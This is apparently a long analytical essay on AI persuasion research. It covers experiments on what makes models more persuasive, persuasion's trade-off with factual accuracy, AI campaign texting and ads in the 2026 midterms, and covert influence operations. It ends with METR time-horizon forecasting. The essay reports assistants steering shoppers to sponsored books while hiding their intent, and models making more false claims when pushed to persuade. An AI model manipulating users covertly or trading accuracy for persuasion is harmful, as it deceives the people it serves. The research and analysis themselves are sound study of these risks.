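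The two results on imitation may be compatible. Dalmiere and colleagues started from a model that had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, so teaching it to argue at all could make it much more persuasive. The Llama models in the levers study could already hold a sensible conversation. The third stage also reused the data from the second, so the model had little new to learn from it. The experiment has weaknesses too. The researchers did not preregister it, and GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text, which is hard to reconcile with the many studies in which GPT-4 persuaded people.

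Other researchers train persuaders against simulated people, which is far cheaper. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for a model with only 4 billion parameters. The model practises on 1,800 scenarios with another AI, which plays a person whose personality and level of trust are hidden. In a similar experiment, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models trained with a varied set of simulated listeners shifted beliefs further in new cases than models trained with perfectly rational ones, apparently by anticipating counterarguments and handling weak evidence more carefully.

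Doing well against simulated listeners is poor evidence that a model can persuade people. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares nine automated persuasion tests on the same 15 models. The average correlation between rankings was only 0.25 among the eight reliable tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another. This was partly because capable models often refused to manipulate, and a refusal scored zero. A model trained to do well on one of these tests might learn very little about persuading people.

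### Instructions

The levers study randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. A basic prompt, which told the model only to be as persuasive as possible, produced an effect of 8.3 points. A prompt to provide facts and evidence produced 10.6, or 27% more. Two prompts based on human campaigning techniques did worse than the basic prompt. One told the model to appeal to the listener's moral values, and the other told it to use "deep canvassing", which draws out a person's own views before arguing. These techniques may still work for human canvassers, because people might find a human's listening more sincere.

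The advantage of the information prompt is consistent with the debater experiments, where persuasion was linked to the number of claims, but it doesn't hold for every model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same prompt with 12,988 Americans in August 2025 and found no overall benefit. The prompt made Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 slightly more persuasive, and GPT-4.1 about a quarter less persuasive.

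Newer models may gain less from prompting than models did in 2025, because they may already argue with information by default, as they would under the best prompt. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated everyday conversations with five models and found that they used logical appeals in 69% of their replies without being told to persuade. Humans used them in only 23% of replies to similar questions on Reddit.

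The best instruction also depends on the goal. In their donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, because earlier research found that conversations dense with facts about an issue were less effective at moving people to political action.

### Personal data

Tailoring an AI's arguments to each person, which many people worry about, has shown only a small measured gain in persuasion. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages GPT-4 tailored using information about each reader worked no better than generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear benefit from tailoring.

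The levers study, which was large enough to detect a small effect, tested personalization by giving models a person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some conditions also their age, gender, education, politics and trust in AI. The researchers put this information into the prompt, the fine-tuning data or the reward model. Personalization added 0.43 points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point, probably because people respond to the same arguments in similar ways. If the strongest case for a higher minimum wage is the strongest for nearly everyone, knowing a listener's age doesn't help much.

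Bad tailoring can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), tailored appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies, but appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. Messages that people like better don't necessarily persuade them more. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations.

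All of these studies used a short profile and a brief encounter. An AI that has talked to someone every day for a year can draw on information about what they fear, whom they trust and which arguments have already failed. Nobody has measured how much more persuasive that information makes it, so the small effect of a profile is only weak evidence against the possibility of the companion bot at level 3.

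### Conversation

The levers study compared conversations with 200-word messages by the same models. GPT-4o's messages moved people by 6.1 points, and its conversations moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5 the figures were 6.9 and 3.6, so conversations were about 50% more persuasive than messages for both models. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for interaction, but their study was much smaller.

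The table converts each gain in the levers study into the increase in compute that would produce it, at 1.59 points per tenfold increase.

| Change | Gain in points | Equivalent tenfold increases in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Reward model added to open models | 2.3 | 1.5 |
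| Information prompt instead of the basic prompt | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Reward model added to developers' finished models | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Personal data | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Some of these gains overlap, so they can't be added together. To estimate the combined effect, the researchers used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the most persuasive mix of model, training, prompt and personal data. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. Among people who initially disagreed, the effect was 26.1 points.

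### The cost in accuracy

In those 500 conversations, 30% of the AI's factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation. An AI with web search rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims in the study, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84).

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The information prompt cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. That version was also about 13 points less accurate overall than the August 2024 version. The reward model lowered accuracy by 2 points, while imitation, which barely affected persuasion, raised it by 5 points.

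Making false claims doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make information up, it made slightly more false claims and was, if anything, less persuasive. A more likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce many claims runs out of accurate ones. A model with better knowledge could then be both persuasive and accurate, and among models with the same post-training, the larger ones were indeed more accurate. The debater experiments also support this, since some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. But developers who select only for persuasion have no reason to expect accuracy as well, because listeners don't seem to penalise errors.

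### Forecasting from compute alone

A forecaster who knew only how persuasion grows with compute could write the relation as:

Effect = a + b × log10(compute)

Here b is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, and a sets the height of the line. Suppose the forecaster wants to know how much more compute would carry a model from the effect of random laypeople in the debater experiments (4.7 points) to that of AI (12.9). Both points are on the same line, so a cancels out:

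Tenfold increases needed = (12.9 − 4.7) / 1.59 ≈ 5.2

That is about 140,000 times as much compute. The uncertainty in b alone gives a range of 3.8 to 7.7 tenfold increases, or about 7,000 to 46 million times as much compute. The largest model in the levers study used about 4.8 tenfold increases more compute than the smallest, which had half a billion parameters. The slope for developers' finished models, 0.32, would give 26 tenfold increases, which is absurdly large.

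A forecast from compute alone would therefore have put AI's victory over the debaters much too late. The formula treats *a* as fixed, but post-training and prompting raise it without any extra pre-training. If the information prompt supplied 2.3 of the 8.2 points and an improvement like GPT-4o's supplied another 3.5, scale would need to supply only the remaining 2.4. That takes about 1.5 tenfold increases in compute, or roughly 30 times as much. This split is illustrative, but it shows how strongly the forecast depends on inputs the formula omits. Those inputs are also hard to predict. Companies plan their computing purchases years ahead, while a change in post-training can unintentionally add several points within months.

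The calculation is also weak because it applies a slope from one study to effects from another. The 4.7 and 12.9 points come from the same experiments, so the gap between them is reliable. But those experiments used ten issues that the debaters had chosen, a prompt that always asked for information, and conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The levers study used hundreds of issues, eight prompts, and conversations averaging nine minutes. Any of these differences could raise or lower the effect by a few points, as much as a hundredfold change in compute would.

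Sometimes even the units differ. Chen and colleagues asked for opinions on a five-point scale and then counted only whether people supported the policy. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition rose by 20 percentage points with AI, compared with 13.5 with a campaign video. This measure counts a move from "neutral" to "agree" in full but leaves out a move from "strongly disagree" to "disagree". Plotted next to the debater results, the 20 points would look like a large increase from 12.9, even though the models in this test were older than some of those that faced the debaters.

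Comparisons within one study are much more reliable because only the input changes. To track progress over time, researchers would need to test old and new models together, on the same issues and with the same kind of participants.

### The limits of a 100-point scale

The straight line also can't continue forever, because nobody can move past 100. The largest possible average effect is 100 minus the average starting attitude. If people start at 50 on average, the limit is 50 points. A model now at 12.9 is far below that, and at 1.59 points per tenfold increase it would need another 23 tenfold increases to reach it.

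Individuals can be much closer. Someone who starts at 90 has only 10 points left to give, so an AI that completely convinced them would register a small effect. This may be part of the reason why AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who started out opposed. One remedy, used in one of the automated tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared, is to divide the shift by the room available:

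Share of room used = shift / (100 − starting attitude)

A 13-point shift covers 20% of the distance to 100 for someone who starts at 35 and 52% for someone who starts at 75. Two studies with the same average effect can therefore show quite different degrees of persuasion if one used more popular policies.

Persuasion may level off well below the maximum the scale allows. The single-message study estimated a ceiling of about 12 points for models without training in persuasion. If that ceiling is real, it limits how much one short text can persuade a reader, and conversations have already exceeded it. Conversation may have its own ceiling, since people have limited attention and are wary of strangers, but the levers study found no sign of one in the range it tested.

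The attitude scale also cannot measure level 4. Two people can both mark 100 in support of a higher minimum wage, even if one will do nothing about it and the other will quit a job to campaign for it. No score on the scale corresponds to superpersuasion, so extending the trend line cannot predict when models will reach it, however much compute goes into the formula.

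## From experimental effects to influence in the world

In an experiment, researchers pay people to read what the AI writes. A campaign or company that wants to change minds usually can't do that, and it has opponents who respond. For a persuasive effect like the 12.9 points in the debater experiments to change anything in society, an AI has to reach people, get them to engage, and persuade them. The effect then has to last, and rivals have to fail to undo it.

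### A million text messages

Across everyone a campaign targets, the average shift is roughly:

Average shift = share reached × share who engage × effect on each person × share of the effect that lasts − shift caused by rivals

Suppose a campaign has an AI text one million voters. All of them receive the message, 1.7% reply, and no rival responds. The AI is as persuasive as the one that beat champion debaters, and it moves each of the 17,000 repliers 12.9 points on a 100-point scale. The average shift across the million is then 0.017 × 12.9, or about 0.22 points. Months later each replier keeps 1.9 points, and the average shift falls to about 0.03.

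The reply rate comes from a real campaign described in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters, and about 400 of the 23,000 texts led to a conversation. The rate was lower in a Wisconsin court election, where an outside group sent chatbot texts supporting candidate Chris Taylor. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received the texts and over 10,000 responded.

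People who sell the technology give higher figures. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), Marty Santalucia, a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political, puts the response rate at 5–10%. But his firm's totals in the same report are 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per 100 texts. The two figures may be compatible, since one voter can receive several texts.

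| Source of the reply rate | Share who reply | Average shift at once, in points | Average shift months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin court election | 0.9% | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Parsi's campaign | 1.7% | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Santalucia's estimate | 5–10% | 0.65–1.29 | 0.10–0.19 |

Even these small numbers rest on generous assumptions, above all that everyone who replies has a conversation like those in the experiments, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Santalucia told CBS News that 10–20% of people who reply stay for at least an hour, though an hour of texting can include long gaps. If only those people moved by the full amount and everyone else did not move at all, the 0.22 points would shrink to between 0.02 and 0.04.

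The calculation also assumes that repliers are as persuadable as experimental participants, but some will be supporters whose support can't rise much, and others will be writing to complain. Finally, it assumes that the text has no effect on the 983,000 people who ignore it. If it irritated them enough to lower their support by an average of 0.22 points, that would cancel the whole gain.

In other ways the example underestimates a campaign's influence. It covers only one round of texts, though a campaign could send more, and it leaves out anyone the repliers go on to persuade.

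### Chatbots in three national elections

The 12.9 points also come from policy questions on which many people have no firm view, and voters may be more attached to a preferred candidate. Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025). Their experiments took place around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, according to a Nature Asia press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

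In the US experiment, 2,306 citizens rated their support for Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Each then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two, chosen at random. The researchers told the chatbot to be respectful and factual and to acknowledge the other person's views. The conversations had three rounds of messages and a median length of about six minutes.

In conversations about policy, pro-Harris chatbots moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards Harris, and pro-Trump chatbots moved Harris supporters 2.3 points towards Trump. CBS News reports that the pro-Harris effect was roughly four times that of typical political ads. People who already favoured the chatbot's candidate became only slightly more supportive. In Canada and Poland, opponents of the chatbot's candidate moved by up to 10 points.

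In an AFP story carried by the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, reported that about one in 25 people in the US changed how they said they would vote, compared with about one in ten in Canada and Poland. A month later, a third of the US effect remained. The effect may have been smaller in the US because settled opinions are harder to move, and Americans had been hearing about Trump for nine years. But the experiments also took place at different times and in different party systems, which could also explain the gap.

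As a rough estimate from these figures, if one in 25 of the 17,000 people who replied to the texting campaign changed their voting intention, that would be 680 people. If a third of them stuck with the change for a month, about 230 would remain. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that modest shifts can matter a great deal in close races. A shift of 230 people could decide a very close race, but it would not decide most elections.

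The chatbot's advantage over advertising also shrinks once the comparison includes time and reach. A conversation took about six minutes, while a campaign ad usually runs for 30 to 60 seconds, so the chatbot had each person's attention for many times longer. A television ad also doesn't need anyone to reply. At 4 points per replier, the texting campaign would move its million voters by an average of 0.07 points. An ad with a quarter of the chatbot's effect would match that average if only 7% of the same voters watched it.

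Participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew that an AI would try to persuade them, which could have made them more guarded than voters who don't realise they are talking to a chatbot. But they had also agreed to listen, which probably matters more.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's success at persuasion in experiments has not carried over to the real world. His main evidence is the US midterm elections of November 2026, in which campaigns used AI to make advertisements and text voters.

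The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimated that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost.

The true total is probably higher. Wesleyan Media Project staff find the ads by looking for disclaimers, following news reports and checking ads for images that appear to be AI-made (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By September they had found 164 ads, 69% of which had no disclaimer, so they could easily have missed others. The jump from 2024 may therefore partly reflect closer attention to AI ads.

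Tadepalli writes that campaigns acknowledged the ads were not very effective. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) quotes strategists who broadly agree. The Democratic strategist Basil Smikle thought many of the ads were too absurd to work. One showed Democratic politicians in ancient Greek dress, plotting inside a Trojan horse. The Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser couldn't remember any of the AI ads but still considered them useful for reinforcing a campaign's themes. These are informed opinions, but nobody quoted in the story had measured the ads' effect.

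Election results are an equally poor guide to an AI ad's influence. In the Texas Republican Senate primary, Ken Paxton's supporters used an AI ad that showed his rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democrat, and Paxton won. His campaign and supporters then made several deepfake ads about the Democrat James Talarico, and Paxton lost.

These ads are weak evidence about the ability that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Their AI chose its own arguments and responded to what each person said. In a typical AI ad, a campaign decides on the message and uses AI to make a cheap video of it, so if the video fails, the reason may be that the message was bad.

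The text-message chatbots are closer to the experiments. Tadepalli says even these didn't work, because 1.7% of targeted voters responded and only 10–20% of those stayed for an hour or more. The original CBS News report gives both numbers, but the 1.7% is from Parsi's campaign and the 10–20% is Santalucia's general estimate. In the KERA News report, Santalucia uses the same 10–20% for people who exchange ten or more texts, which could take far less than an hour.

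Few people engaged with the chatbots, and neither report describes a comparison group, so we can't tell whether the chatbots changed the minds of those who did. Parsi's campaign also used its chatbot partly to learn what voters thought. It scored each voter's agreement with the campaign, and Parsi then phoned many of those who disagreed with him.

People may be even less willing to talk to an AI by phone. DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn't* describes a trial in the 2024 election cycle in which an AI made almost 1,000 calls for an Ohio congressional candidate. Nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing a voice that introduced itself as an AI volunteer.

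### Inferring persuasion from polling errors

Tadepalli finds the polls more compelling evidence than the response rates. He reasons that if AI messages had changed minds, there should have been a late swing towards whichever side used them most, and the polls would have partly missed it. Republicans bought most of the AI ads, so they should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

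Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) found an average polling error of about 4 points across 27 races for governor and senator. Pew's researchers thought it was much too early to identify the cause, but a week later Strength In Numbers' *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (2026) traced most of the error to turnout. Pollsters had reached a fairly representative set of people but misjudged which of them would vote.

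One piece of evidence is that the problem got worse when pollsters tried to identify likely voters. In the 25 cases where a poll's likely-voter result was more Republican than its registered-voter result, the likely-voter results missed by an average of 4.4 points and the registered-voter results by 2.6. The newsletter's own final poll also got vote switching about right. It found that 9% of 2024 Trump voters who were certain to vote would support a Democrat for the House, and a survey of the actual electorate found 7%.

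That small difference is in the direction Tadepalli was looking for, since a late AI campaign that won some Trump voters back to the Republicans would also lower the figure from 9% to 7%. The gap is within the poll's margin of error, so it isn't evidence that the ads worked. But it shows that the ads could have had a modest effect that was too small for the polls to detect.

The expected effect is also far smaller than ordinary polling error, which since 1998 has typically been about 2.8 points in one direction or the other. The texting example produces a shift of 0.22 points among the people targeted, and less across a whole electorate. Advertising might do more, but AI ads were probably only around 3% of political ad spending. The Wesleyan Media Project had identified just under $80 million of AI ads by early September, and its *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) puts total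 spending on political ads at almost $3 billion by 9 August. The share is approximate because the two dates don't quite match.

A late swing would also leave out much of any effect from earlier ads. If an ad changed someone's mind in June, October's polls would already include the change. More than half of the $187 million appeared in the count after early September, though, so some late effect is possible.

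The same reasoning can also lead to the opposite conclusion. The chatbot campaigns described above all supported Democrats or candidates Democrats favoured. Democrats beat their polls, so someone could use Tadepalli's method to argue that AI conversations succeeded. That conclusion would be just as weak, because nobody knows what the results would have been without AI, and nobody can infer this from the polls.

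The polls make it unlikely that AI ads moved the whole electorate ten points towards Republicans in the final weeks, because the polls would then probably have overestimated Democrats. But the polls can't distinguish an effect of half a point from no effect.

### Covert influence operations

Governments that run covert propaganda have fewer scruples than election campaigns. Since 2024, OpenAI has reported on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli describes the first report, which covered five operations. None scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying.

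These operators could produce as much text as they liked but had no audience, so they failed at the engagement step. A more persuasive model wouldn't have helped them much. Tadepalli makes a similar point about a social media campaign that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, uncovered. Hundreds of fake accounts were arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips to China. He doubts that a post from an unknown account has ever changed anyone's mind on the subject, though he offers no measurement.

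OpenAI's first report is now old, and the company can see only what people do with its own models, so it would miss an operation that runs a downloadable model on its own computers. Clumsy operations are also easier to catch, so they are probably overrepresented in the sample. The report is good evidence that AI did not make propaganda succeed automatically in 2024, but weaker evidence about the best operations today. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert operations now use AI for two-way conversations, which might be more effective than posts that few people read.

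### The case for limited influence

Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, accepts that AI can persuade people but expects its influence to stay limited for the foreseeable future. Simon's reasoning is that it is hard to get people's attention and even harder to change their existing views.

Cost estimates support Simon's point about attention. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and co-authors that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with an AI chatbot and $100 with traditional campaign methods, once the price of reaching people is included. That saving of roughly a quarter to a half is worthwhile but not revolutionary. AI has made the conversation itself almost free, so most of the remaining cost is finding people to talk to.

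Simon's claim about existing views is less certain. The small US effect in Lin and colleagues' study supports it, but the debater experiments give some evidence against it. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. But someone can oppose a policy in a survey without having thought about it much. If Simon is right, AI should do much worse with people who have argued for their position in public or built a career on it, and these experiments didn't look at such people separately.

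Tadepalli adds that participants in experiments may trust the AI by default. Rivals can attack that trust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting misconceptions about economics when people believed it was politically biased. A campaign facing a rival's chatbot may not need better arguments if it can convince voters that the chatbot is partisan. It can also deploy its own chatbot. If two equally persuasive chatbots reached the same voters, their effects would largely cancel, even though each would show a large effect in an experiment.

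Tadepalli also sees persuasion as a rare case in which researchers can check AI's test results on a "fuzzy" task, one whose success is hard to score, against what happens in the world. If the results don't carry over for persuasion, he suggests, they may not carry over for other fuzzy tasks, including parts of AI research. This doesn't follow if the results fail to carry over because people ignore the AI's messages. Unread texts don't test a chatbot's persuasive skill, and an AI doing research inside a company doesn't have to get strangers to open its messages.

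### When people come to the AI

The strongest reply to Simon and Tadepalli is that many people already give AI their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. AI summaries also appear in ordinary web searches, and Campaigns & Elections' *The 'Do My Own Research' Voter Has a New Research Assistant* reports a Pew finding that 79% of Americans under 30 see them at least occasionally.

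In the reach calculation, this changes the share who engage. Suppose 30% of voters discussed an election with an assistant that favoured one candidate, and each moved 4 points. The average shift across all voters would be 1.2 points, compared with 0.07 for a texting campaign with the same effect per person. The 30% is illustrative, and the example assumes nobody notices the bias. Still, an assistant could have many times the influence of a campaign chatbot without being more persuasive.

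The company that runs an assistant decides how it behaves, and Rand warned in Futurism's *Based Voters* that AI companies could meaningfully change people's minds if they set their models up to favour one side. An assistant can also favour a side without anyone intending it. Campaigns & Elections asked Google's AI what Jack Ciattarelli, the Republican candidate for governor of New Jersey in 2025, would do about healthcare. The answer's sources included two organisations that had endorsed his opponent but none of his own pages, which were hard for AI systems to read.

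People also use an assistant repeatedly, so its effects might build up. If each monthly conversation left a shift of 1.9 points and these shifts added up, the total after a year would be about 23 points. The real figure is probably much lower, since later conversations would repeat many of the same arguments. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude's advantage shrank after people had caught it arguing for wrong answers. An assistant that is right about recipes and tax forms all year might instead gain trust that could make it more persuasive on other subjects.

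Some people open up to chatbots quickly. Santalucia told CBS News about a woman who texted with one of his firm's chatbots for 30 to 45 minutes, then described coming to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never told anyone about. This is one anecdote from someone who sells the product, but it suggests that people can come to tell an AI things they would rarely tell a canvasser.

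### Steering what people buy

The clearest evidence that an assistant can influence its own users comes from a shopping experiment. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a real Kindle catalogue. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored, usually without telling participants. Some used an ordinary search page that ranked these books higher, and the others asked an AI assistant for recommendations. The assistants ran on five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

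| How the books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI listed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| AI tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI tried to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the search page had little or no effect and the persuasive assistant roughly tripled that rate. Listing the sponsored books first made no clear difference, so most of the effect came from what the assistant wrote. The labels and warning did not significantly reduce the effect. An assistant that hid its intentions was less persuasive, but it still did far better than the search page, and few people noticed.

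The stakes were low. After choosing, participants could swap their book for $1, and only between 30% and 39% kept the book. That share did not differ significantly between the search page and the assistants, so people who had talked to a persuasive assistant seemed to value their choice about as much as anyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuasive assistant.

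People's choices between unfamiliar novels are much easier to influence than their choices between political parties. Most readers have no loyalty to defend, and no rival is telling them to pick a different book. Many everyday decisions are like this, and people increasingly ask AI about them. Salvi and colleagues cite figures showing that 30–45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products. If AI reaches level 3, it may do so in shopping well before elections.

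All of these calculations average over large groups, which is the wrong measure for decisions made by a few people, such as a minister or a company's board.

### Evidence that AI had reached level 3

Level 3 means large and lasting effects outside experiments, so a test needs a definition of "large". A reasonable threshold is an average shift of 5 points that is still present after six months, counting everyone the AI targeted, including those who ignored it. This is about the same size as the shift measured immediately after one paid conversation with a random layperson. The texting campaign's effect is 0.03 points by this measure, and would have to be about 150 times larger to reach the threshold.

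Researchers would still need to assign people at random, but they could do this while people went about their normal lives. The obvious method is to text half of a voter list and compare the two halves. Unfortunately, a small average effect takes an enormous sample to detect. For an 80% chance of finding it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

People per group = 2 × (2.8 × 25 / effect)²

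Here 25 is the assumed standard deviation of attitudes, in points, and 2.8 is the usual multiplier for this kind of test. Detecting an average effect of 0.22 points requires about 200,000 survey answers in each group.

A campaign could make the test much cheaper by waiting until people replied, then randomly giving some of them the persuasive chatbot and others a chatbot that only explained how to vote. Everyone in the comparison would have engaged, so people who ignored the text would no longer dilute the effect. Parsi's 400 repliers, split into two equal groups, would have been enough to detect an effect of about 7 points if they had all answered a survey afterwards. To detect 1.9 points months later, a campaign would need about 2,700 people in each group. Multiplying the result by the reply rate would give the average effect across everyone the campaign had texted.

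Researchers could study assistants' influence through the way companies release updates. If an update changed how an assistant discussed a policy and reached some randomly chosen users months before others, any influence should appear as a growing difference between the two groups' opinions. Behaviour would be better evidence than opinions, because people can't easily exaggerate it. Researchers could look at donations, party registration and voting in politics, and at whether shoppers kept buying a promoted brand after the promotion ended.

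AI companions are closest to Barnes's original example and would need the longest test. Researchers could offer volunteers a year of free access to one of two companions, identical except that one favours a particular policy, and question them again six months after that access ends. With about 10,000 people in each group, the study could detect a difference as small as 1 point.

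## Dating a threshold by extrapolating trends

The usual way to date a capability threshold is to measure an ability repeatedly, fit a trend and extend it until it reaches the threshold. This requires many comparable measurements. Software has the best series, because METR has tested models released since 2019 on programming and research tasks. The software forecasts therefore show roughly the best the method can do, and persuasion has no similar series.

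### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes.

METR first finds out how long each task takes people, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. It pays professionals with about five years' experience, on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and a program checks the results. METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

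Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / h)^b)

Here h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + 1), or half.

The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. A model also doesn't have an even chance at every task near its horizon. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

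### From a trend to a date

If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, then after t months it will be:

h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/d)

The starting horizon is h0, and d is the number of months each doubling takes. To find when the horizon will reach a threshold H, a forecaster rearranges the formula:

t = d × log2(H / h0)

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If the threshold is a month of full-time work, or 167 hours, the horizon must grow 6.2-fold, which takes 2.6 doublings. At that rate, AI would reach the threshold in about 9.5 months, in early September 2027.

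The doubling time may not stay at 3.6 months. It was about 7 months over the whole period from 2019, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The table shows what happens if growth returns to that rate.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 | 18 |
| Ten work months (1,670 hours) | 6.0 | 21 | 42 |

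Setting the threshold ten times higher adds only about 12 months at the faster rate, so forecasters who disagree widely about how high it should be may still agree fairly closely on the date. Disagreement about the doubling time matters more the further away the threshold is.

The blog post *METR Time Horizons* argued in early 2026 that growth had sped up to about tenfold a year as companies spent more on reinforcement learning. Companies can increase this spending very quickly only while it is a small share of their computing budget, and the post therefore expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months is almost exactly tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not shown up by November 2026.

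### Errors in the starting point

Forecasters know the doubling time better than they know the horizon itself. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons moved by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction. In the example above, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date by about four months, and a 10% change in the doubling time shifts it by one. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

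Estimates for single models are much less certain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. At the current pace, AI takes more than a year to improve from the low end of that range to the high end. One cause of the uncertainty is that too few long tasks have reliable human times. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

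Changing the tasks can also make horizon estimates from different dates hard to compare. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. At 3.6 months per doubling, the best horizon should have reached about 75 hours by late November, but METR's figure was 27 hours. AI progress may not have slowed at all, because the November tasks were new and harder and the February figure could easily have been too high. A doubling time calculated from just these two figures would be wrong.

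### A different date for each kind of task

The choice of tasks can matter more than any of these errors. METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If both grow at the same pace, visual computer use is 19 to 24 months behind. By contrast, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. On that estimate, AI has already passed the one-month threshold for some software work.

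Real research is harder for agents than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That puts their 50% horizon at very roughly 2 to 3 hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. At METR's doubling time, a tenfold gap delays a threshold by a year.

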